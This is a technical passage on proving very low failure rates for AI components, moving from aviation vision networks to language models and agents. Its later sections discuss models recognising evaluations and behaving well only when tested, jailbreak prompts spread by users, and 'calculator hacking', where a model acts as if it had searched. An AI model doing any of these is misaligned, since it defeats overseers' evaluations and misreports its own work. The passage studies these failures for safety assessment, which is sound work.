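| Major | 30 | 300 |
| Hazardous | 0.3 | 3 |
| Catastrophic | 0.003 | 0.03 |

For a major condition, a tenfold increase would be obvious within a month, because about 25 failures would occur instead of two or three. For a hazardous condition, three failures in a year would be strong evidence, because the chance of three or more at the permitted rate is only 0.4%, but people might already have been hurt by then. For a catastrophic condition, the fleet would have a 55% chance of flying for 20 years at ten times the permitted rate without an accident. Counting failures can therefore enforce the milder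 targets but can't protect anyone against a violation of the strictest one.

EASA also wants applicants to collect data on near misses, which are far more common than failures. The braking system needs six detections to confirm a sign, so a sign with only six or seven is a near miss. If the network misses each image independently with a probability of 10%, then 0.43% of signs are near misses, about 85 times the share that the system overlooks. If the miss rate rises to 12.4%, the share of near misses rises to 1.07%. The system can count near misses without labels, and because the fleet passes 1.5 million signs a year, the increase would be clear within days.

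The count would not reveal a sign that the network misses in every image, because the system never confirms such a sign and so records no near miss. Pilots who look out of the window are the most likely to notice the omission, and their reports may be the only evidence of it. Those reports may not always be available. EASA (2026) put a third issue of the concept paper out for comment until 12 August, and it extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

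## Adding other evidence when testing alone falls short

A large fleet can collect the evidence for a limit of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour in weeks, but it needs ten years for $10^{-7}$ and a thousand years for $10^{-9}$. Engineers can justify lower limits with fewer tests by adding a second channel, starting from a prior belief, simulating rare failures, extrapolating from smaller errors, proving a property mathematically or monitoring the component in flight. Each of these methods replaces missing data with an assumption, and the assessor has to decide whether anything supports that assumption.

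### Two channels and the correlation between their failures

Suppose a landing system contains two networks and becomes unsafe only if both fail on the same approach. If each fails with probability $10^{-4}$ and they fail independently, both fail with probability $10^{-8}$. Testing that figure directly takes 300 million failure-free approaches. Testing each network separately takes about 37,000 failure-free approaches, with $\delta$ split between the two bounds, so relying on independence requires about 4,000 times fewer tests in total.

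Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, work out what remains of this saving without independence. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two networks' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together,

$$p_{\text{both}}=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Probability that both fail, for $p=10^{-4}$ | Improvement over one network |
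|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 99 times |
| 0.57 | $5.7\times10^{-5}$ | 1.8 times |
| 0.74 | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | 1.4 times |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest average correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between pairs of small image classifiers. They trained the classifiers to recognize handwritten letters or photographs of animals and vehicles. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each learned from a different half of the data. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. On the letters, each network was wrong on about 9% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.8% of images, but a correlation of 0.71 implies 6.5%.

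The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident. So when one network made a confident mistake, the other nearly always made one too. A system that hands over to the pilot only when its networks are unsure would not catch those shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues could reduce the average correlation to zero through training, but this made the networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit lowered the correlation more efficiently, though not to the level that the testing argument requires.

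All these networks fail far more often than once in 10,000 inputs. The correlation could be lower for better ones, but an applicant would have to show that. Getting close to $10^{-8}$ requires a correlation of around $10^{-4}$, and by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, establishing this takes about 270 million paired trials, nearly as many as the direct test. The correlation depends on how often both networks fail together, which happens too rarely to observe.

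### Shared mistakes in programs and language models

Software engineers had the same hope for separately written versions of one program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main run of a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about $7\times10^{-4}$.

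At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them, although less than one joint failure would be expected if the two failed independently. Their correlation is 0.59, about the same as for Gottschalk's networks.

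Without copying from one another, four of the students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also point out that they tested one small program, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

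In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from five suppliers. On 429 inputs, at least two of the 48 accepted programs failed together, compared with 115 expected. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the specification asks for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

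Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach useful, because a majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. They also report that 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures. Of these 11,844 groups, 10,296 included at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, which guaranteed a correct majority. The drop in the average is mostly due to a single program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group usually outvote. Voting removes mistakes that only one program makes but leaves shared ones, so the worst group still failed on 419 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one.

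Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A comparator that raises an alarm when two channels disagree would miss every case where they chose the same wrong option. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so redundancy may become less useful as models get better.

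A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

The second channel can be something simpler than another network. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system in which channel A is complex and has a known failure probability $p_A$, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. They start with the case where either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state.

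The system then fails only if A fails and B fails too, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. With $q_B$ for the probability that B is imperfect,

$$\Pr(\text{system fails})\le\Pr(\text{A fails and B is imperfect})=p_A\,q_B .$$

The two channels' failure probabilities can't be multiplied in this way, because a difficult input makes both channels more likely to fail. But whether B is perfect was settled when engineers built it, so a difficult input, such as a sign covered in snow, can't change that.

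In the emergency-braking example, A could be the sign detector. B could be a short program that compares the aircraft's position with a surveyed list of No Entry signs and warns the crew near each one. If $p_A=10^{-4}$ and $q_B=10^{-3}$, the system fails on at most one sign in ten million. This meets the limit of $2\times10^{-6}$ per sign for a major failure condition, but not the limit of $2\times10^{-8}$ for a hazardous one. Errors in the list or the position would need a separate allowance for failures.

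The $10^{-4}$ can come from 30,000 encounters without a failure. The $10^{-3}$ is much harder to justify, because nobody can observe it as a frequency by running B. In principle, an assessor could look at 3,000 programs of similar size that engineers had verified in the same way. If none had ever been found to contain a fault, the zero-failure bound would give 95% confidence in $10^{-3}$. No such collection is available, so the number will usually be an expert's judgement of how likely the proof, the compiler or the specification is to contain a mistake.

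Testing B can add little to the expert's confidence that it is perfect. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that B is perfect and knows that an imperfect B would fail, on average, at least once in 10,000 demands. About 47,000 demands without a failure would then raise the expert's confidence to 99.9%. But if an imperfect B might fail only once in ten million demands, the same test would hardly change the expert's belief.

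*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a B with very rare faults. If B fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ except in doubtful cases, which have probability $q_B$, the system's failure probability is at most $p_A q_B+\varepsilon$. To keep this bound near $10^{-7}$ in the example, $\varepsilon$ must be around $10^{-8}$, which again has to come from analysis, not from tests.

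The product also requires that the doubts about A and B are unrelated. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, describe the bound as one for the "aleatory level", meaning that it treats $p_A$ and $q_B$ as known. Suppose the 0.1% doubt about B is entirely the chance that both teams worked from a wrong requirement, in which case A would fail on one demand in a thousand. The test wouldn't reveal these failures if its labels followed the same requirement. The system's failure probability would be $10^{-3}\times10^{-3}=10^{-6}$, ten times the claimed value.

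A camera network can serve only as channel A in this scheme, because nobody can plausibly claim that it never makes a mistake.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a component before testing it, such as a careful development process. A Bayesian analysis can take those reasons into account, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of $p$, and few assessors could defend one. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of a prior and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that part.

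Suppose the assessor is willing to say that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and wants to show that $p$ is at most a larger value $b$. The least favourable prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $b$, where a bad component has the best chance of passing. After $n$ trials without a failure,

$$\Pr(p\le b)\ge\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

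For $b=10^{-4}$, an ordinary test takes 30,000 trials at 95% confidence. If the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$, 8,300 trials are enough. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the method needs 33,000 trials, slightly more than the ordinary test. If the assessor is 95% sure, it needs none, because the prior belief already meets the required confidence.

The proportional reduction in testing is the same at every target. For a target of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, a 90% belief in $10^{-10}$ reduces the required testing from three billion hours to 830 million, which would still take a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes 280 years.

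The FAA's limit is an average probability, so an assessor could instead ask for the expected value of $p$ after the test. Suppose the prior is a 90% belief that the component never fails. The worst case now puts the other 10% at a failure rate of about one in $n$ hours, since a higher rate would probably have shown up in the test and a lower one would do less harm. The expected value is then at most about $0.04/n$, so meeting a limit of $10^{-9}$ takes 39 million hours, or 13 years of flying. This would greatly reduce the testing needed, but it requires a component that is probably perfect. If the assessor can only claim that $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected value may not fall below about $\varepsilon$.

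Researchers in this group have applied the method to road tests of driverless cars. At RAND's benchmark, a 90% prior belief that the cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to 76 million. The researchers have also applied the method to neural networks, with a prior based on verification during development. For a camera network, this prior is the weak point because it has to be formed without the test data, and few methods other than testing could make anyone 90% sure that a network misses at most one sign in 100,000.

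### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can produce rare conditions as often as engineers like. Importance sampling uses this to estimate a small failure probability with few runs. The team draws conditions from a distribution $S$ in which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure with the ratio of its probability in operation, $Q$, to its probability in the simulation:

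$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1_f(x_i)\,\frac{Q(x_i)}{S(x_i)} .$$

Suppose a certain gust of wind occurs on one landing in 100,000, and the system fails on 1% of landings with that gust and on no others. Its failure probability is $10^{-7}$ per landing. To estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%, the team needs about 100 failures, which takes about a billion ordinary runs. If the team instead simulates only landings with the gust and weights each failure by $10^{-5}$, it needs about 10,000 runs to get 100 failures. This reduces the number of runs by a factor of 100,000, the inverse of the gust's probability.

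This calculation depends on three things the runs don't test. If the gust is three times as common as the weather records suggest, the true failure probability is three times the estimate. If the system also fails in low sun on one landing in a million, the true probability is eleven times the estimate, yet the estimate still looks precise because no run included low sun. And the simulator may be wrong. With $d$ for the probability that a real landing would fail where the simulated one succeeds,

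$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{simulated}}+d .$$

If the simulator wrongly shows a safe landing once in 100,000 landings, the system's failure probability could be $10^{-5}$, no matter how many simulations the team runs. Showing that $d$ is at most $10^{-7}$ takes 30 million real landings, each compared with its simulation, so the team would have to do the direct test anyway. It could instead compare only landings in the gust. If 3,000 of these all match their simulations, the team can show that the disagreement rate in the gust is at most 0.1%, which adds only $10^{-8}$ to the total. But the team must then assume that the simulator is right about all other landings.

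Splitting is a related method for teams that don't know in advance where failures lie. They simulate ordinary landings, keep the 10% that drift furthest from the centreline, continue from those with new random disturbances, and again keep the worst 10%. Seven such stages reach a probability of $10^{-7}$. With 6,300 runs per stage, or about 44,000 in all, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate if the stages are independent. Splitting works only if failures develop gradually, because a landing in which the network suddenly mistakes a taxiway for the runway doesn't pass through the earlier stages.

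Aviation already uses simulation as safety evidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching for failures and estimating their probability was an important part of the safety case for the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Such a simulation has to reproduce how aircraft move, and one for a neural network that processes camera images also has to reproduce what the camera sees.

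### Extrapolating from smaller errors

Extreme value theory estimates the probability of errors larger than any in the data. For most common distributions, the amounts by which errors exceed a high threshold $u$ follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If $k$ of $n$ errors lie above $u$, then

$$\Pr(\text{error}>u+y)\approx\frac kn\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

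Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is 0, the tail falls exponentially, as $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is positive, very large errors are more common, and if it is negative, errors have a maximum.

Suppose an error above 10 metres is unsafe for the network that estimates the distance to a sign. In 10,000 encounters, 100 errors exceed 3.2 metres, $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres, and the best estimate of $\xi$ is 0. The formula then gives the probability of an unsafe error as $0.01\times e^{-13.6}$, or $1.2\times10^{-8}$ per encounter. Testing that probability directly would take about 250 million encounters, 25,000 times as many as the formula used. But with only 100 large errors, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, and the result is extremely sensitive to $\xi$.

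| Shape $\xi$ | Probability of an error above 10 metres |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0.2 | $1.4\times10^{-5}$ |

All four values of $\xi$ are within two standard errors of the estimate. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the team would need 10,000 large errors, which would require a million encounters. If the errors come from a simulator that makes them 10% too small, a $\sigma$ of 0.5 should be 0.55, and that correction alone raises the probability by a factor of 3.4.

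Extrapolation also assumes that the largest errors have the same cause as the moderately large ones. The 60-metre errors in the conformal example came from mistaking another object for the sign. If that happens once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no such error. The team would then report $1.2\times10^{-8}$ when the true probability is $10^{-4}$. Extrapolation is easier to justify for physical quantities such as wind speed, which often have smooth tails, than for the errors of a network that can confuse one object with another.

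### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification can avoid statistics altogether. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace does this for networks that approximate a known function. Engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region. Where the proof fails, they generate more data and divide the region further.

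Suppose a network estimates stopping distance from speed. Between 100 and 101 knots, the correct distance runs from 495 to 505 metres. A solver finds that the network's output for any speed in that range must lie between 496 and 507 metres. The error therefore can't exceed 12 metres, the difference between 507 and 495. If the threshold is 15 metres, the region passes. If it is 10 metres, the engineers split the region and try again, because both distance ranges shrink in smaller regions.

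A proof that covers every region has no confidence level, and it holds for any distribution of inputs within the verified range, even if conditions shift towards snow or higher speeds. Engineers replace the missing data with knowledge of the correct function, including how much it can change between the points where they have calculated it. The proof also relies on the solver being sound and on the sensors reporting the true speed.

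Clavière limits the method to inputs with few dimensions and clear bounds. With 100 intervals for each input, three inputs give a million regions, which take 17 minutes if the solver needs a millisecond per region. Five inputs give ten billion regions and take four months, although dividing only the difficult regions would reduce this considerably. Ten inputs give $10^{20}$ regions. The method is therefore realistic for networks that replace lookup tables, compute aircraft performance or suggest an altitude from a few measurements.

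A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and dividing the range of each into just two intervals would produce so many regions that their number has 45,314 digits. More fundamentally, nobody has a formula for identifying which images contain a No Entry sign, so there is no correct function to compare the network with. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods among the evidence for learned components, but they don't say how much evidence is sufficient for a given severity.

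### Monitors that check the network in flight

If engineers can't prove that a vision network is right, they can still check each answer for consistency. The landing system of Valentin and colleagues finds the four corners of the runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each. It then calculates the aircraft position that best fits those corners and where the corners should appear from that position. If the network's corners differ from these by much more than the estimated uncertainties, the system rejects the answer. GPS receivers use a similar check to find faulty satellites.

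The four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation use up six, leaving two for the check. If the network is right and its uncertainties are correct, the sum of the squared, scaled differences follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. A threshold of 13.8 then gives false alarms on 0.1% of images. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest raising its stated uncertainties by about 20%. Without that correction, the false alarm rate would be about 0.8%.

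The paper tests the monitor on 1,261 validation images by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place. The altered cases were clearly separated from the normal ones, but the paper doesn't give a miss rate. Even if the monitor had caught all 1,261, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.24%, and that bound would apply only to this kind of mistake.

The monitor can't detect corner errors that together fit a possible aircraft position. Valentin and colleagues note that perfectly correlated errors can fit one exactly. For example, if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners are wrong but the check still passes. The monitor's code may be simple enough to be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, but it would still accept the wrong runway. A comparison with satellite navigation, which doesn't use the camera, could reveal the mistake.

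As with the fog monitor, the assessor needs a figure for the miss rate $m$, this time on real failures of the network. If the network fails on a share $p$ of approaches, undetected failures occur on a share $pm$. For $p=10^{-3}$ and a limit of $10^{-7}$, the miss rate can be at most $10^{-4}$, which takes 30,000 network failures, all of them detected. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, the team has to record

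$$\frac{3}{m}\times\frac1p=\frac{3}{pm}=30\text{ million approaches},$$

exactly as many as a direct test of the complete system. The monitor makes landings safer, but it doesn't make the safety any cheaper to prove. A team can save tests only by creating failures artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did, and it then has to show that the monitor catches real failures at least as often as the artificial ones.

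## Applying the bounds to language models and agents

Language models have no agreed unit of exposure comparable to flight hours in aviation, so the same risk can look large or small depending on whether a supplier states it per message, per conversation or per week of use. The assumption that operation resembles the test also fails for language models. Some users search for failures, an agent's actions change the inputs it receives next, and a model may behave differently when an input looks like a test.

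### The unit of exposure

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and causes a certain serious harm with probability $10^{-9}$ per user per week. The number matches aviation's strictest limit, but the harm would occur about once a week. If each user sends 50 messages a week, the supplier could describe the same risk as $2\times10^{-11}$ per message. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by multiplying the failure probability per query by the expected number of queries, which gives the same expected number of failures whatever the unit.

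The choice of unit matters most for agents, which carry out tasks through long series of actions. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a bound for conversations. If the model responds safely with probability at least $\underline p$ in every state the conversation can reach, all $k$ turns are safe with probability at least $\underline p^{\,k}$. For $\underline p=99.9\%$, this gives 98% for 20 turns but only 74% for 300. The braking system could tolerate a few missed images by voting across images, but one harmful action can make an agent's whole run unsafe, so an assessor should count complete runs.

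Complete runs are expensive, so tests tend to be small. If an agent finishes 122 runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 2.4% per run. At a million runs a week, that result is compatible with as many as 24,000 weekly failures.

Wide use also produces data quickly. A billion users generate three billion user-weeks in three weeks, while a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes needs a thousand years to fly three billion hours. But someone has to check the conversations, and users bear the risk before the evidence is available.

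### Users who search for failures

A test on ordinary messages measures how often ordinary users encounter a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows why a determined user may be much more likely to get one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful instructions on another. The paper calls the chance of the harmful result the query's elicitation probability. If it is 1%, a user who sends the query 300 times has a 95% chance of getting harmful instructions at least once.

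Users can also share prompts that defeat the safeguards. Suppose one such prompt makes up one in 100 million ordinary messages, and someone posts it online. If its share rises to one in 100,000, the density ratio $B$ is 1,000, and the failures it causes become a thousand times as common even though the model is unchanged. No earlier sample of traffic can limit $B$, because users choose the prompt knowing that it works. Testers can imitate such users, but the failure rate they measure applies only to attackers with the same skill, time and information.

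### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a sign detector has no influence on which sign the aircraft passes next. For example, an agent that deletes a configuration file at step 40 receives error messages from step 41 onwards that don't appear in recordings of an agent that kept the file. The input distribution therefore depends on the model, and a new version can shift it even if the users and their tasks stay the same.

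Treating each run as one trial solves part of the problem, as counting signs did for the braking system, but the runs must still be independent. If a thousand agents edit the same code or exchange messages, they may all fail for the same reason, in which case their runs provide little more evidence than a single run.

Testers also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it could cause the harm they want to measure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a second language model to imitate the tools the model would call, working from recordings of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator gained access to the original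 recording, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that share rose to 49.5%, close to chance. This is good evidence that typical continuations look realistic, but weaker evidence about rare failures, which may depend on unusual states that the simulator gets wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results in testing and in operation are no longer exchangeable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures the ability to recognise a test but not the propensity to act on that recognition, because methods for measuring the propensity are still immature. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. For agent transcripts, the figure was 95%.

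Williams and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they asked GPT-5.2 directly. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious format features, such as exam-style questions, seem to explain most of this difference. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test was rarer, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests and 0.018% of real traffic.

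A model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, as a developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones. It also describes a case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

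A larger test does not solve this problem. Let $r$ be the share of test inputs that the model recognises as tests, and $s$ the share of real inputs that it mistakes for tests. In the worst case, it never fails on inputs it takes for tests and fails on a share $f$ of the others. Then

$$p_{\text{test}}=(1-r)f,\qquad p_{\text{operation}}=(1-s)f .$$

With $r=98.9\%$ and $s=5.38\%$, the failure probability in operation is 86 times as high as in the test. Supporting a limit of $10^{-5}$ would take 26 million trials without a failure instead of 300,000. With $r=100\%$, the test never shows a failure, whatever $f$ is, so even a billion trials provide no evidence about operation. These measurements show that models have the information they would need to behave this badly, but not that any current model does.

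The better remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, but this may work only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting.

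### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues reduce the difference by building the test from real use. They take a conversation with an existing model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next response. Automated graders then count how often it misbehaves. In these replays, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

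The method lets a developer publish a forecast before release and check it afterwards. The researchers did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, although they revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half between models, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

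The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. The main cause was probably a difference between the simulated and the real environment, so replaying more conversations would have reduced the sampling error but left the forecast too low.

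The study also contains a binomial bound much like those an aviation assessor would compute. The researchers wanted to show that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain frequency. They audited about 700,000 responses from real traffic after the release, assuming that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would discover any kind that occurred at least ten times. Dividing a 5% error probability among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each, so the detectable frequency $\theta$ satisfies

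$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta)<10\big)=0.005,\qquad\text{which gives }\theta\approx2.86\times10^{-5}.$$

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about the audit has little support. The only evidence is that the same procedure would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, in an earlier model. A kind of misbehaviour that the audit cannot recognise could be far more frequent than $\theta$. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Even if every assumption holds, a service that produces a billion responses a week could have 28,600 cases among them without exceeding the bound.

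### Guarantees for factual answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, which is hard to do for a language model because nobody can list every text it might write. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by treating a vague statement as a set of specific ones. For example, "She was born in France" covers every town in France, so making an answer less specific has the same effect as widening an interval.

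In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and divides it into separate claims. The system scores each claim based on how many of five further answers repeat it, then deletes claims that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, people check the claims in each calibration answer, and the team finds the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim in that answer is true. With 50 calibration answers and a permitted error rate of 20%, the system uses the 41st smallest of these thresholds. By the usual ranking argument, a new answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim.

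Mohri and Hashimoto annotated 50 answers from each of three collections. For biographies, 25% to 30% of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. The system raised this to about 80% by deleting roughly half the claims. For mathematical problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

These improvements are useful but fall far short of a safety target. Fifty calibration answers cannot support an error rate below 1 in 51. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. When the team calibrated on random halves of the data, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. An empty answer counts as correct, so a strict target may leave the user with no information. The method also limits only falsehood, so harmful but accurate text, such as instructions for making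 a poison, would pass.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the approach to reasoning, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that withhold a whole answer when they are unsure. If the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of inputs and the limit for the answers it gives is $\alpha$, it must withhold at least

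$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of its answers. For $\mu=24\%$ and $\alpha=10\%$, that is 15.6%. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the minimum approaches $\mu$, since the system has to withhold every wrong answer, and it reaches that minimum only if its confidence score separates right from wrong perfectly. Kotte also moved thresholds from one data set to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the limit. The limit failed in 14 of them, and adaptive conformal inference did no better.

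### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures from what happens inside the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on three very small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose single words or word fragments that each model would produce with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs. To check the estimates, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. An output with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value is itself uncertain by about half.

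Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and for the rarest outputs it often finds none. An alternative splits each internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, much as the two-channel argument assumed independent failures.

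*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal states instead. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An assessor would prefer errors in that direction, but a method that overestimates in small models may not do so in a large one. Both studies cover only single-word outputs, whereas the harms that worry developers usually involve long answers or many actions.

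Jones and colleagues made forecasts for full-size models by extrapolating from the most dangerous queries in a test. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%.

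They tested this on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts have no confidence level, and they assume that test queries and real ones have the same distribution, so they don't account for users who adapt. They also have the usual weakness of extreme value theory, which is that the worst queries may succeed for a reason that no test query shares.

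A newer method, described in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's outputs until a rare failure becomes common. It then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This estimates the failure rate for a given prompt, so an assessor would still need to know how often users send such prompts.

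### Numerical risk limits for advanced AI

All these methods produce a rate, which is evidence of safety only if there is a limit to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most developers of advanced AI usually rely on a different kind of limit, capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger protective measures. It cites proposals by Koessler and colleagues, among others, to make these thresholds more robust with quantitative risk tiers and models of specific scenarios.

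One reason to want numbers, given in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), is that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in building a biological weapon identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. A framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) has the same problem because it sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

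A numerical limit would also let engineers derive requirements, as they do for aircraft. Suppose a developer allows one serious failure a year in a service that handles a billion conversations a week. The limit per conversation is then $1.9\times10^{-11}$. Showing directly that the service meets it would take 156 billion conversations without a failure, which is three years of the service's entire traffic.

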